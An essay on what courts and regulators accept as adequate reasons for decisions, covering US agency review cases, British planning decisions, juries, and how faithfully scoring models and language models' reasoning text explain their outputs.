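# What courts and regulators accept as adequate reasons, and what this means for AI explanations

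## What a duty to give reasons asks for

A duty to give reasons is a legal obligation to tell people the reasons for a decision that affects them. Public agencies have this duty for many of their decisions, and US lenders have it when they turn an applicant down. Doctors have a similar duty to explain what a treatment involves before a patient agrees to it. A *statement of reasons* is the text in which a decision-maker explains a decision to someone. In all three fields, the law accepts explanations that leave a great deal out, and courts and regulators have had to work out how much is enough. Their answers matter again now that computer models are used in many such decisions and some of the models generate explanations themselves.

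### One refusal and three questions

Suppose Ms Hale rents a flat in an English town and claims housing benefit, a payment towards rent for people on low incomes. The council uses a computer model to score each claim from 0 to 100 for the risk that something in it is wrong, and her claim scores 87. Because of the score, the official handling her claim checks it more closely and finds an electricity bill for the flat in a man's name. The official refuses the claim without asking her about the bill, but would have phoned her to ask if the score had been 20. In the refusal letter, the official writes that she lives with a partner whose wages she did not declare, and that their combined income exceeds the limit. The man is her brother, who moved out in the spring.

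British authorities use computers to score benefit claims, but the known systems select claims for review and do not refuse them. The Guardian reported in June 2024 that more than 200,000 people had been wrongly investigated over housing benefit because of an automated system at the Department for Work and Pensions, the ministry responsible for benefits. About two-thirds of the claims the system marked as high risk over three years were legitimate. In the department's pilot, by contrast, two in three high-risk claims were being paid the wrong amount, according to Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024). In November 2026 the department was testing an AI model that selects claims for review in Universal Credit, another means-tested benefit. It said staff would make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select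 Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

When Ms Hale asks "why?", she may want to know which rule and facts justify the refusal. The letter states both, but the facts it gives are wrong. A *justifying reason* is a consideration that supports a decision, whether or not it influenced the decision-maker.

She may instead want to know what caused the refusal. An honest reply would have to include the score, because without it the official would have picked up the phone. The score is an *operative reason*, a consideration that actually influenced the decision-maker, but the letter omits it.

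Or she may want to know what to do next. Then she needs to be told that the electricity bill counted against her, that her brother's new tenancy agreement would probably resolve that problem, and that she can ask the council to reconsider.

*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) holds that an explanation should let an observer tell how far a particular input influenced the result. It can do so by listing the main factors, by showing whether changing one factor would have changed the decision, or by accounting for different outcomes in two similar cases. These causal explanations suit lending and discrimination cases, where people want to know whether income or race affected the decision. They suit public agencies less well, because an agency must also show that its grounds are good. *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and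 Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) distinguishes an explanation, which identifies the factors that led to a decision, from a justification, which also gives reasons why the decision is right and just.

### Who gets the reasons, and when

| Field | What the law mainly asks | Who receives the reasons | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative law (the law of public bodies) | What justifies the decision? | The person affected, the public and any reviewing court | With the decision, or afterwards on request |
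| US credit notices | What caused the refusal? | The applicant | After the decision |
| Medical consent | What does the person need to know to act next? | The patient | Before the decision |

A court reviewing an agency's decision looks for coherent grounds. A US lender must send an *adverse action notice* giving the *principal reasons*, the few factors that counted most against the applicant. A doctor must disclose *material information*, which is information that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant when choosing. Medical consent differs from the other two because the patient receives the information and then decides, so the doctor has no past decision to defend.

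These are only tendencies. A credit notice also helps people apply more successfully next time, and courts applying administrative law look into the causes of a decision when they suspect *pretext*, a stated reason that hides the real one.

Practice also varies within a field. *The Housing Benefit Regulations 2006* require British decision notices to tell people that they can request a written statement of reasons, so Ms Hale may have to ask for a full statement. She can then seek a reconsideration or appeal to an independent tribunal, as Test Valley Borough Council's *Disagreeing with a Housing Benefit decision* describes for its own residents. An American refused a housing voucher should get reasons without asking, because the federal rule, the eCFR's *Informal review for applicant*, requires the refusal notice itself to contain a "brief statement of the reasons" and to describe how to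 obtain a review.

### What reasons are for

In the English planning case *Oakley*, Lord Justice Elias listed the usual benefits of giving reasons (quoted in UK Human Rights Blog's *Thinking about reasons again*, 2017). Having to give reasons focuses the decision-maker's mind, which makes a lawful decision more likely. Reasons promote public confidence. They help the people affected to judge whether the decision was lawful, and to appeal or go to court if it was not. Giving reasons also respects a person's interest in understanding the decision, and perhaps in accepting it.

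The reasons in the letter give Ms Hale a chance to correct a mistake. Because the letter mentions a partner, she can reply that the man is her brother. If it had cited only the income limit, she would have had to guess what the mistake was. A tribunal can also check the claim that she has a partner against the evidence.

It is harder to say whether giving reasons disciplines the people who write them. Doshi-Velez and colleagues cite research in which having to explain a decision sometimes improved people's choices and sometimes made them worse, and other research showing that people are bad at reporting the grounds of their own decisions. This may be true of judges too. In *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009), the American legal scholar Frederick Schauer describes a widely held view that judges often sense the right outcome and only then look for law to support it. But judges also speak of judgments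 that "will not write" because they cannot find that support. This seems to be a kind of discipline, and it works even if the published reasons are not the ones that moved the judge. Correcting a decision demands more, because the reasons given must be the ones that produced it. If the score rests on a false record, Ms Hale can disprove the finding about a partner and still score 87 when she next applies.

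Wasserman Rozen and colleagues add that giving reasons strengthens the decision-maker's authority, since people accept a decision more readily when it is explained. This benefits the council at least as much as Ms Hale, and a well-worded bad reason might secure that acceptance as well as a good one.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues also propose three conditions under which society demands an explanation: the decision affects someone else, there is value in knowing whether it was wrong, and there is some ground to suspect that it was. The third condition fits the three fields poorly, because a refused borrower is owed reasons, and a patient is owed information, whether or not anyone suspects an error. People often first suspect an error after reading the statement of reasons.

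### Adequate and exhaustive

*Adequate reasons* meet the legal standard for their setting, though they leave much out. An *exhaustive explanation* would account for everything that contributed to the decision, and none of the three fields requires one. For Ms Hale, it would have to cover every setting of the scoring model and the past claims behind it, the official's training, the office's backlog that week and the history of the income limit. In *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights held that even a court deciding a criminal case need not answer every argument in detail, so long as its decision shows that it addressed the essential issues. How much a court must write depends on the kind of decision.

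The simplest argument against requiring reasons for every decision is that giving them takes time. Doshi-Velez and colleagues give the example of doctors, who explain their decisions to senior colleagues when newly qualified but not once they are experienced, because by then they make fewer errors and their time is more valuable. Schauer observes that a trial judge who had to justify every "sustained" and "overruled" would bring the trial to a standstill.

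Mr Justice Sedley set out further objections in the High Court's *R v Higher Education Funding Council, ex parte Institute of Dental Surgery* (1993). A funding body had rated the Institute's research at level 2, which directly affected its grant. The Institute went to court to find out why, but lost. In the passage that the New Law Journal quotes, Sedley saw much to be said for giving reasons, but thought a duty to do so can burden decision-makers unduly, make a divided panel look unanimous, and force people to explain value judgments that are sometimes hard to put into words. It can also encourage hostile readers to search the reasons for new grounds of challenge. 11KBW, a barristers' chambers, notes a similar worry in *Oakley* about reasons that have to survive careful scrutiny by lawyers.

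Reasons can also be too long to help the reader. Twenty pages on Ms Hale's refusal would make it hard for her to notice the mention of her electricity bill, the one item she can do something about.

Another argument against giving reasons is confidentiality. A neighbour may have tipped off the council, or the firm that built the scoring model may treat its workings as a trade secret. This supports withholding a name or a formula, but the council can usually still state the ground of its decision. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that one can learn whether a factor mattered by varying the inputs and observing the result, without revealing the system's internals.

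Schauer's argument, made in the article "Giving Reasons" (1995) and again in *Thinking Like a Lawyer*, applies to short reasons as much as to long ones. It starts from the observation that a reason is nearly always broader than the decision it supports. For example, a doctor who prescribes a statin because a patient's cholesterol is high has given a reason for prescribing it to every similar patient, though other considerations may sometimes outweigh that reason.

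Giving a reason therefore creates a commitment. If I say that I donate to Oxfam because it feeds starving children in Africa, a friend can fairly ask me to support another charity that does the same. I may find a difference between the two, or be out of money, but I owe the friend an answer. Schauer compares this to promising, because other people rely on the reason, and it is wrong to invite that reliance and then undercut it.

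When a court or council gives a reason, it limits its freedom in cases it has not yet seen. Suppose the council writes that an electricity bill in another adult's name proves a shared household. It will eventually meet a widow who never took her late husband's name off the account, and it will have to refuse her or explain why she is different. A cautious official therefore writes narrowly, and Schauer does not regard this as laziness. But a narrow reason gives Ms Hale less to hold the council to, and much of the value of reasons is that they help keep decisions consistent between like cases.

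The commitment a court makes by giving a reason is also only presumptive. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the US Supreme Court refused to let courts enforce racial restrictions in property deeds, reasoning that court enforcement turns private discrimination into state action. The Court later declined to apply that reasoning to wills, trusts and trespass, which courts also enforce.

### Juries

Juries are hard to reconcile with the claim that giving reasons does all this good. They decide some of the most serious questions a person can face, and in many countries they don't give reasons for their verdicts.

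Richard Taxquet stood trial in Liège with seven others over the murder of a Belgian politician. The jury received thirty-two questions. Four concerned Taxquet, and they asked only in general terms whether he was guilty of murder and attempted murder and whether he had acted with premeditation. The jury answered "yes" to all four, and the court sentenced him to twenty years. The European Court of Human Rights found a breach of his right to a fair trial. It held that the accused and the public must be able to understand the verdict, but that juries need not give reasons if other safeguards make this possible, such as the judge's directions to the jury, precise questions, and a right of appeal. In the earlier French case of Maurice Papon, the jury had answered 768 questions, which were precise enough to make up for the missing reasons.

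At the time of the judgment, ten European states kept a traditional jury, in which lay jurors decide on guilt without professional judges. These juries generally gave no reasons for their verdicts, but Spain and the Swiss canton of Geneva required reasons, and Belgium had just passed a law requiring the main reasons.

Defending juries' exemption from giving reasons, Belgium argued that jurors draw their legitimacy from representing the people. Ireland argued that secrecy lets jurors speak frankly, and that a duty to give reasons would change the nature of the institution. Doshi-Velez and colleagues also report the arguments that jurors who had to explain their verdicts might drift towards popular but legally wrong ones, and that challenges to their reasoning would clog the courts and weaken confidence in trials. Schauer mentions the difficulty of getting twelve people to agree on common grounds,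 and compares the jury's silence to the secret ballot.

The comparison with voting seems weak, since no voter sends a particular person to prison. The argument from frankness is better, but it mainly supports keeping the jury's discussions secret. Spanish juries do that and still give a succinct statement of the evidence they relied on. Geneva's experience is a reason for caution, though. According to Solicitors Journal's *Judge and jury*, the canton required reasoned verdicts from 1992, somewhat unsuccessfully, and later abolished jury trial.

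The substitutes can also fail. In *Lhermitte v. Belgium* (2016), another case about an unreasoned verdict, the majority of the European Court of Human Rights found no violation. The dissenting opinion (available on Lexploria) argues that even after reading the national courts' reasoning in full, the defendant could not have understood why they held her criminally responsible.

### Scoring models, language models and faithfulness

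The argument from frankness does not apply to a computer model. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that a machine feels no social pressure, so it does not need the protection the law gives jurors. The difficulty with models is finding out what they did.

A *scoring model* like the council's is a program that turns facts about a claim into a number. The facts are its *inputs*: the rent, say, or how often the tenant has moved. The simplest kind multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

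score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is an input and each w is its weight. A computer adjusts the weights until the scores match the known outcomes of past claims as closely as possible. Anyone who has the weights for a formula like this can work out how much each input added to the score. In many models, though, the effect of one input depends on the others. Four changes of address might raise the score of a 25-year-old tenant but make no difference for a 60-year-old, so no single weight captures what the moves contributed.

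Developers train a *language model* on a vast body of writing to predict what comes next, then train it further to follow instructions. It produces its answers piece by piece. An official could give a model Ms Hale's file and ask for a recommendation. Many current models write step-by-step *reasoning text*, which researchers also call chain of thought, before they answer. This text reads much like a statement of reasons, but the model generates it in the same way as the answer, and readers cannot tell from its tone whether the steps led to the answer.

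*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation represents what drove a model's output in a given case. Doshi-Velez and colleagues show how one might measure it for a scoring model. They treat the explanation as a simple rule that makes its own prediction from the same inputs. The rule is faithful in a particular case if its prediction matches the model's output and still matches when the inputs change slightly. An inspector could then work out how often a system's explanations are faithful and in which cases they fail.

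Suppose the council's software reports that Ms Hale's rent produced her score of 87. Someone can test this by lowering the rent in her record, leaving everything else unchanged and running the model again. If the score stays at 87, the explanation is in doubt. If changing her four recent moves to one lowers the score to 30, the moves were an operative reason. The test can miss reasons when either of two inputs would have been enough for a high score, because changing one at a time leaves the score high. Doshi-Velez and colleagues also warn that a model can reconstruct a person's age or sex from records such as shopping habits, so leaving an input out does not guarantee that it played no part.

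A faithful explanation describes only what caused the score. An accurate account of the score of 87 would not settle whether frequent moves are a fair reason for suspicion. It also would not explain why the official then decided to refuse without phoning Ms Hale.

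## How US courts judge an agency's reasons

US judges must assess whether a federal agency had good enough reasons for a decision without making the decision themselves, because Congress has given that job to the agency. They do this largely by reading the agency's statement of reasons.

### What the statute requires

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 governs most federal agencies and contains very little about reasons. Much of an agency's work is making *rules*, which are binding general standards such as a safety standard for cars. An agency usually publishes a proposed rule, invites anyone to comment, and then issues the final rule with a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose. An agency that denies someone's written request must briefly state its grounds, unless it is confirming an earlier denial or the grounds are obvious. A court must set aside agency action that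 it finds "arbitrary" or "capricious".

The Supreme Court requires an agency to look at the relevant data and explain its action itself, with a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". The words "arbitrary" and "capricious" do not refer to reasons, and judges could have read them as a ban on irrational decisions only. The Court rejected roughly that reading when the Department of Transportation argued that courts should uphold a rule as readily as a statute, which survives if a judge can think of any rational basis for it.

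### *State Farm* and the missing airbags

The department made that argument in the Supreme Court case *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co.* (1983), usually known as *State Farm*. The case concerned Standard 208, a federal car safety standard that had already been the subject of about sixty rule-making notices. The 1967 version required seatbelts, but too few people fastened them. The department therefore turned to *passive restraints*, which are devices that protect people without their having to do anything, such as airbags and automatic belts attached to the car door. In 1977 it ordered carmakers to fit one or the other in all new cars by model year 1984. Its road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths and more than 100,000 serious injuries a year.

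In 1981, under a new president, NHTSA withdrew the requirement before it took effect. In 1977 it had expected airbags in 60% of new cars and automatic belts in 40%. By 1981 the carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99%, most of which owners could detach and leave detached. NHTSA concluded that it could no longer predict a real gain in safety, and that $1 billion was too much to spend on an uncertain gain. It also feared that drivers would see the belts as pointless regulation and turn against later safety measures. Insurers sued to challenge the withdrawal.

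All nine justices faulted this reasoning because, if carmakers were going to choose belts that didn't work, the government could prohibit those belts. NHTSA still accepted that airbags were effective, yet its statement never discussed requiring airbags alone. Lawyers defending the withdrawal offered the Court some reasons against airbags, such as the difficulty of fitting them in small cars, but the Court would not accept reasons that the agency itself had not given.

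NHTSA's failure to discuss requiring airbags seems to have been fatal because the agency's own argument supported that option. The standard already listed two devices, one of which was airbags. The agency's finding about detachable belts, if true, was a reason to remove those belts from the list, leaving airbags. The Court did not hold that NHTSA had to require airbags, or that an agency must discuss every conceivable alternative.

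The justices split 5–4 over the belts themselves. In surveys of Volkswagen Rabbits, drivers used ordinary belts 34% of the time and automatic belts 84% of the time. NHTSA discounted these figures because the cars had a device that kept them from starting unless the belt was fastened, and because people who chose such cars were not typical buyers. The Supreme Court accepted that this judgment was within the agency's expertise. But the majority thought NHTSA had overlooked that an ordinary belt must be fastened on every trip, whereas an automatic belt, once attached, keeps working until someone detaches it. Between 20% and 50% of motorists wore belts some of the time, and automatic belts could protect them on trips when they would have forgotten to fasten an ordinary one. The agency could still conclude that belt use would hardly rise, but it had to address this point rather than just cite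 "substantial uncertainty".

Justice Rehnquist, writing for the four dissenters on this issue, thought NHTSA's explanation was "by no means a model" but good enough. The agency had predicted a small rise in belt use and judged it not worth the cost. Both sides applied the same test to the same few pages, so it is hard to call either side plainly wrong.

The opinion also contains the list of defects that lawyers have cited ever since. Normally a rule is arbitrary if the agency:

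- relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider;
- entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem;
- gave an explanation that runs counter to the evidence before it; or
- gave one so implausible that neither a difference of view nor the agency's expertise could account for it.

Nothing on the list requires an agency to make the best decision or explain it exhaustively. Most of the litigation is about whether the agency entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem, and judges have considerable discretion in interpreting "entirely" and "important."

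### Reasons that a court can follow

In the same paragraph as that list, the Court repeated a more forgiving rule from *Bowman Transportation, Inc. v. Arkansas-Best Freight System, Inc.* (1974). Courts will uphold a decision of "less than ideal clarity" if they can reasonably discern how the agency reached it.

In *Bowman*, the Interstate Commerce Commission, which then licensed trucking companies, had let three new firms carry goods between the Southwest and the Southeast. The applicants had shown the Commission their rivals' slowest deliveries, chosen to make the existing service look bad. The rivals replied with studies of every delivery for the same customers in the same period. The Commission gave these fuller studies little weight because they covered a period after it had announced the hearing. It did not spell out why this mattered, but firms that know they are being watched may deliver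 faster than usual. A lower court found the Commission's treatment of this evidence arbitrary. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed because other evidence supported the finding that new competitors would improve the service, even though it agreed that the Commission had been inconsistent about another set of exhibits.

A judge may therefore fill in a step that the agency evidently took but explained badly, but may not supply a ground that the agency never reached. In *Bowman* the Commission had mentioned the dates of the studies, and a reader could work out why they mattered. In *State Farm* the agency had written nothing about an airbags-only rule. In cases between these two, a lot depends on how hard the judge is willing to look for the agency's reasoning, a question that divided the Supreme Court in 2024.

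### Comments that need an answer

An agency that invites comments on a proposed rule must answer the significant ones. Courts developed this duty, which the Act does not state explicitly. They did so partly because inviting comments would be pointless if agencies could ignore them, and partly because an unanswered criticism may point to an important aspect of the problem that the agency failed to consider. In *Home Box Office v. FCC* (1977), the federal appeals court in Washington, which hears many challenges to rules, described significant comments as those that raise a point that, if true, would cast doubt on the agency's position and call for a change in the rule. Agencies need not reply to speculative comments that have no factual or policy basis.

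The hard case is the Supreme Court's *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024). Wind carries ozone-forming gases across state lines, so the Clean Air Act requires each state to limit pollution that drifts into its neighbours. If a state's plan for doing this falls short, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must impose its own. In 2022 EPA proposed to reject the plans of more than twenty states and replace them with a single federal plan. To decide how far power plants and factories should cut their emissions, it looked for the "knee in the curve", the point beyond which more spending would bring very little improvement. It then applied the same level of cost in every state the plan covered.

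Courts began suspending EPA's rejections of the state plans, and eventually the federal plan could not apply to 12 of the 23 states it was meant to cover. Those 12 accounted for over 70% of the emissions EPA had planned to address. Some of the remaining states, together with industry groups, argued that the knee might have moved as a result, and that EPA had never explained why it would not.

EPA had written a clause into the rule to keep it in force for whichever states were left, and had defended the clause by citing public health and the need for certainty. Justice Gorsuch and four colleagues said this showed only that EPA knew about the problem, and "awareness is not itself an explanation". EPA had to explain why the plan would still be cost-effective with only some of the states, though it did not have to analyse every possible combination. At the hearing, the government's lawyer could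 not say for certain that the analysis would have produced the same result. The Supreme Court suspended enforcement against the challengers during the litigation because they were likely to win.

Justice Barrett's dissent, which three other justices joined, began with what the commenters had written. The passage closest to the objection at issue was one sentence from the Air Stewardship Coalition, which said that EPA would have to "conduct a new assessment and modeling" if it ended up treating the state plans differently. The group was complaining that EPA had proposed a federal plan before it had finished rejecting the state plans, and EPA had answered that complaint by citing its legal deadlines. The sentence did not mention the knee in the curve or explain why fewer states would shift it.

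Barrett also thought that EPA's path was easy enough to discern. As she read the rule, the cost limits came from nationwide data about each technology. For example, EPA used national figures to estimate that fully running a power plant's existing pollution-control equipment would cost about $1,600 per ton of emissions avoided. Some commenters had asked EPA to use data from only the covered states, and EPA had explained its choice. If the limits never depended on which states took part, losing 12 states would not change them. The majority replied that the government had not made this argument, and that parts of the rule did seem to use state data.

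Barrett appears to have the better reading of the comment. Few officials in 2022 would have read that sentence as raising the majority's question. The question was reasonable, but it became urgent mainly because of what the courts did afterwards, and a duty to answer comments is poorly suited to catching problems that become urgent later. Fortin's essay on the case, *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency*, likewise describes the Court as faulting EPA over a "single oblique reference". A post on Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, observes that the justices seemed to assume that ignoring a significant comment makes a decision arbitrary. They disagreed about what counts as a significant comment.

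EPA's response to the comments ran to nearly 1,100 pages. If one sentence in the comments can stop a major rule, a sensible agency will answer every point, and the "concise general statement" will become even longer.

### Changing course

Agencies reverse their policies, often after elections. Rehnquist remarked in *State Farm* that a new administration is a perfectly reasonable basis for reweighing costs and benefits. The majority did not dispute that, but held that an agency that changes its policy must give a reasoned analysis of the change.

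In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Supreme Court clarified what an agency must explain when it changes a policy. The Federal Communications Commission had long tolerated a single swear word on live television, but then decided that even one could break the rules on indecency. The Court upheld the change by 5–4. It held that an agency must show that it knows it is changing position and give good reasons for the new policy, but does not have to prove that these reasons are better than the old ones. The agency must give a fuller explanation if the new policy rests on facts that contradict its earlier findings, or if people have come to rely heavily on the old policy. Justice Breyer, dissenting, thought the agency should have to explain why it no longer accepted the considerations that had once persuaded it, as well as why the new policy was sensible.

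Agencies sometimes change policy because an election has changed their priorities, and the majority's test lets them act on those priorities without inventing new findings to justify the change. Breyer's demand is harder to meet honestly in such cases, though it is attractive because most people would ask an agency why it changed its mind.

The deciding question in the Supreme Court's *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025) was whether the agency had changed its position at all. In 2021 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refused more than a million applications to sell flavoured e-cigarettes. It had stated in slides that "no specific studies" would be necessary, but it turned down two makers of dessert, fruit and candy flavours for lacking clinical trials, long-term studies or other evidence of similar rigour. The makers complained that this contradicted what the FDA had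 told them. The justices unanimously found no change, because across its guidance the FDA had mentioned many kinds of evidence, warned that some were weak, and never committed itself to a minimum.

The makers also argued that the FDA had concentrated on cartridge devices and then refused flavours for every kind of device. The Court saw no inconsistency, and added that the FDA had good reasons even if there was one. Young people had moved from flavoured cartridges to flavoured disposables, which suggested that flavour was attracting them. The Court also found no reliance on the old approach that it would protect. In an earlier case it had protected an industry's decades of reliance, but these firms had merely hoped for lenient enforcement.

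This gives agencies an incentive to keep their guidance vague, since they may have to justify departing from clear guidance. Schauer's argument about reasons as commitments would predict this incentive. Justice Alito, writing for the Court, conceded that the guidance may have led applicants to expect an easier test. The Court also assumed, without deciding, that the requirement to explain a change covers informal guidance. The Regulatory Review's *Recent E-Cigarette Decision Leaves Unanswered Questions* (2025) lists this as an open question.

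### How much detail a court may demand

Two months after the e-cigarette ruling, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Court resisted demands for more detail. The National Environmental Policy Act requires agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. The Surface Transportation Board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil from Utah's Uinta Basin, after producing a study more than 3,600 pages long. The appeals court in Washington annulled the approval because the Board had not looked closely enough at the extra drilling the railway would encourage, or at the refining of the oil hundreds of miles away.

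The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that courts should defer heavily to an agency's reasonable choices about the scope and detail of such a study. The Board did not have to analyse other projects that it did not regulate and that were separate in time or place. He added that a short study can be detailed enough, and that a flaw in a study does not by itself justify annulling a project's approval unless there is reason to think the agency might have refused it had the study said more.

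It isn't obvious how to reconcile *Seven County* with *Ohio*, decided less than a year earlier. One difference is that EPA had failed to explain a premise of its own method, while the Board had left out the consequences of decisions that were for others to make. Three justices who agreed with the result relied on a similar distinction. They reasoned that the Board had no power to reject a railway because of what people would do with the oil, so studying those uses could not have affected its decision. *Seven County* also concerns a statute that requires a study and leaves the outcome to the agency, and lower courts may or may not extend its deference to agencies' reasons for rules in general.

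### What happens when reasons fail

A court that finds an agency's reasons inadequate normally sends the decision back to the agency, which is called *remand*, rather than making the decision itself. The principle comes from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943) and rests on the fact that Congress gave the judgment to the agency. A judge who thinks of a better argument for the same result therefore has no authority to adopt it on the agency's behalf. The agency may reach the same result again if it can give adequate reasons for it.

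Often the court also annuls, or *vacates*, the decision, which restores the old position while the agency tries again. Sometimes it leaves the decision in force during that time. In *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993), the appeals court in Washington weighed how serious the flaw was, and so how likely the agency was to repair it, against the disruption that annulment would cause. This choice can matter more to a car factory or a power plant than the court's finding that the reasons were inadequate.

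A court may also find an error and still let the agency's decision stand, because the Administrative Procedure Act requires judges to consider whether a mistake did any harm. The FDA's treatment of e-cigarette marketing plans tested the limits of this rule. The agency had told e-cigarette makers that their plans for keeping products away from young people would be "critical". It then declined, for the sake of efficiency, to evaluate them. The FDA no longer contested that this was an error. It argued that reading the plans would have made no difference, because it had since read very similar plans from other firms and refused them too.

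A lower court had held that an error is harmless only if the law would have required the agency to reach the same result anyway. The Supreme Court rejected this test as too strict. For instance, sending a case back may be pointless if one of an agency's many findings is unsound. But the justices were also wary of the FDA's argument. They quoted the appeals judge Henry Friendly, who wrote that a court should generally send a case back even when it sees a strong possibility that the agency would reach the same result by other reasoning. They left the lower court to apply these principles to the marketing plans. The boundaries of harmless error remain unclear, according to The Regulatory Review.

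The rule in *Chenery* would mean very little if courts always excused an agency's faulty reasons because it would have refused anyway. But sending a case back helps nobody if the official is certain to reach the same decision. The sensible course depends on how often agencies change their decisions when cases are sent back, and there is some evidence on that.

### What agencies do with a second chance

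In *To the Chevron Station* (1990), law professors Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott traced what happened to cases that federal appeals courts sent back to agencies in the mid-1980s. In about 40% of them, the challengers won major changes in the agency's position. The figure covers many kinds of agency decisions and legal errors, including misread statutes, so it does not isolate the effect of inadequate reasons. Still, sending a case back is often more than a formality.

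William Jordan's *Ossification Revisited* (2000) used a narrower sample and examined how often agencies still carried out their policies after losing in court. It covered rules that the appeals court in Washington sent back between 1985 and 1995 for inadequate reasoning. The agency still carried out its policy in about 80% of cases. The two results are compatible, since an agency can concede something important to a challenger and keep most of what it wanted. Neither study had a comparison group, and some agencies would have revised their decisions without a court ruling, especially after a change of government.

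Standard 208 shows that the outcome can be mixed. NHTSA's parent department reconsidered and issued a new version in 1984. According to a Justice Department brief, it required passive restraints in all new cars after a four-year phase-in starting in September 1986. Carmakers could again choose between airbags and automatic belts, and the department promised to drop the requirement if states with two-thirds of the population passed mandatory seatbelt laws. State Farm challenged this version in court and lost. The insurers had won an explanation and a passive restraint requirement, but not an airbag requirement, and Congress did not legislate for one until 1991.

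### Does review slow agencies down?

According to another Justice Department brief, nearly fifteen years of analysis, rule-making and litigation preceded the 1984 standard. Critics of the courts call this kind of delay *ossification*. Thomas McGarity, a law professor who set out the argument at length in 1992, blamed several things, including White House review, but gave the courts a large share of the blame. An agency can't predict which gap a judge will notice, so it spends years defending every point. It also puts off revising old rules, because that would mean repeating the whole process. Some agencies avoid making rules altogether and use informal guidance or case-by-case action.

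Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst made this case in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), using NHTSA as their example. In 1972 an appeals court accepted the idea of passive restraints but found the agency's test procedures too imprecise. Mashaw and Harfst describe how, after such setbacks, the agency gradually retreated from setting new safety standards and turned to recalling defective cars, which judges readily approved. They argue that recalls did much less for safety. This is the most worrying version of the objection, because the harm comes from the absence of rules that were never proposed and so never reached a court.

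Jordan's figures are one reply, since the courts are not blocking much if most rules survive being sent back to the agency. But the figures cover only rules that an agency had finished. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tried a broader test in 2012, using data on the Interior Department's rules from 1950 to 1990. They found that the department kept issuing many rules, and fairly quickly, as procedural demands grew. Richard Pierce answered in the same year that most of those rules were minor, whereas the complaint had always been about major and contested ones. His criticism seems fair, because we learn little about the few rules that cost billions from a count of all rules.

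Another reply is that the delay brings better work from the agency. William Pedersen, a lawyer at EPA, wrote in 1975 that the prospect of judges examining the data and methods strengthened the hand of staff who wanted to do the work properly against colleagues who wanted to finish it quickly. This is one insider's account, but studies of returned rules would miss the benefit he describes, since a better-reasoned rule may never be challenged.

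Judicial review also slows the repeal of rules as much as their adoption. NHTSA quickly withdrew Standard 208, and passive restraints would have been delayed longer if the courts had let the withdrawal stand. Nobody seems to have settled whether the courts' decisions led to more deaths in the 1970s than they prevented in the 1980s.

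## How brief the reasons for an individual public decision may be

A US agency may need hundreds of pages to explain one rule for a whole industry, but an official who decides one person's case usually writes a page or two. Courts in the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and the European Union have had to decide when that is too little. British and Australian public bodies have no general duty to give reasons, so the question arises there when a statute requires reasons or, in Britain, when a court holds that fairness requires them.

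### Covering the main issues

Mrs Porter, a Romany woman of 62, had lived since 1985 without planning permission in a mobile home on her own land in the Buckinghamshire Green Belt, countryside that planning policy protects from building. She lost planning appeals in 1994 and 1998, but in 2002 another inspector let her stay. Policy allowed this only in "very special circumstances". In a few short paragraphs, the inspector identified these as her Romany status, her lack of anywhere else in the area to go, and her chronic illness, and added that since 1998 the council's own sites had filled up and her health had become much worse.

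The council challenged the decision, and the Court of Appeal quashed it because it needed "a much fuller analysis". The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, restored it. Lord Brown's summary of the law in that case, *South Bucks District Council and another v. Porter* (2004), usually known as *Porter (No 2)*, is still the standard British account.

Reasons must be intelligible and adequate. A reader must be able to see why the inspector reached the decision and what the inspector concluded on the "principal important controversial issues", including how the inspector settled any dispute about law or fact. The inspector need not mention minor points. The Court of Appeal had criticised the inspector for not discussing the unlawfulness of Mrs Porter's long stay on the site. The House of Lords thought this hardly mattered, because her case rested on her health and lack of alternatives,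 not on how long she had been there.

Reasons can be brief, and the detail required depends on the nature of the issues rather than their importance. Nobody in Mrs Porter's case disputed the law or, by the end, seriously disputed the facts. The inspector had to judge whether her hardship outweighed the harm to the Green Belt, and there is a limit to how far anyone can explain a judgment like that. Lord Brown accepted that others might have decided differently, but wrote that "there is no mystery as to what moved the inspector".

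The reasons must not leave a substantial doubt about whether the decision-maker made a legal error, such as misunderstanding a policy. Judges are reluctant to find such a doubt, but one did in a case from Doncaster. An inspector had let a Romany family stay in the Green Belt only because a move would disrupt two children's schooling. The judge was so perplexed that he could not tell whether the inspector had applied the right test. In practice, a surprising decision needs more explanation than an expected one, even if the importance of the decision makes no difference.

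Reasons should also help a developer who loses to judge the chances of a different scheme, and help objectors who lose to see what the decision means for later applications. Judges read the letter straightforwardly, as addressed to people who already know the dispute. In an earlier case, Lord Justice Hoffmann said, "The inspector is not writing an examination paper." A challenge succeeds only if the poor reasons have caused the challenger *substantial prejudice*, meaning real harm.

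A long document can still fail this test. *Dover District Council v CPRE Kent*, decided by the UK Supreme Court in 2017, concerned a developer's plan to build 521 homes and a retirement village in a protected valley near Dover, and a hotel on a nearby hill. National policy allowed major building in the valley only in exceptional circumstances. The council's planning officers wrote a 135-page report advising councillors to approve 365 homes and keep the most exposed land clear. The councillors approved all 521. The notice of permission ran to more than 50 pages and listed 183 conditions, but it gave no reasons for the approval, although environmental assessment regulations required the council to give the main ones.

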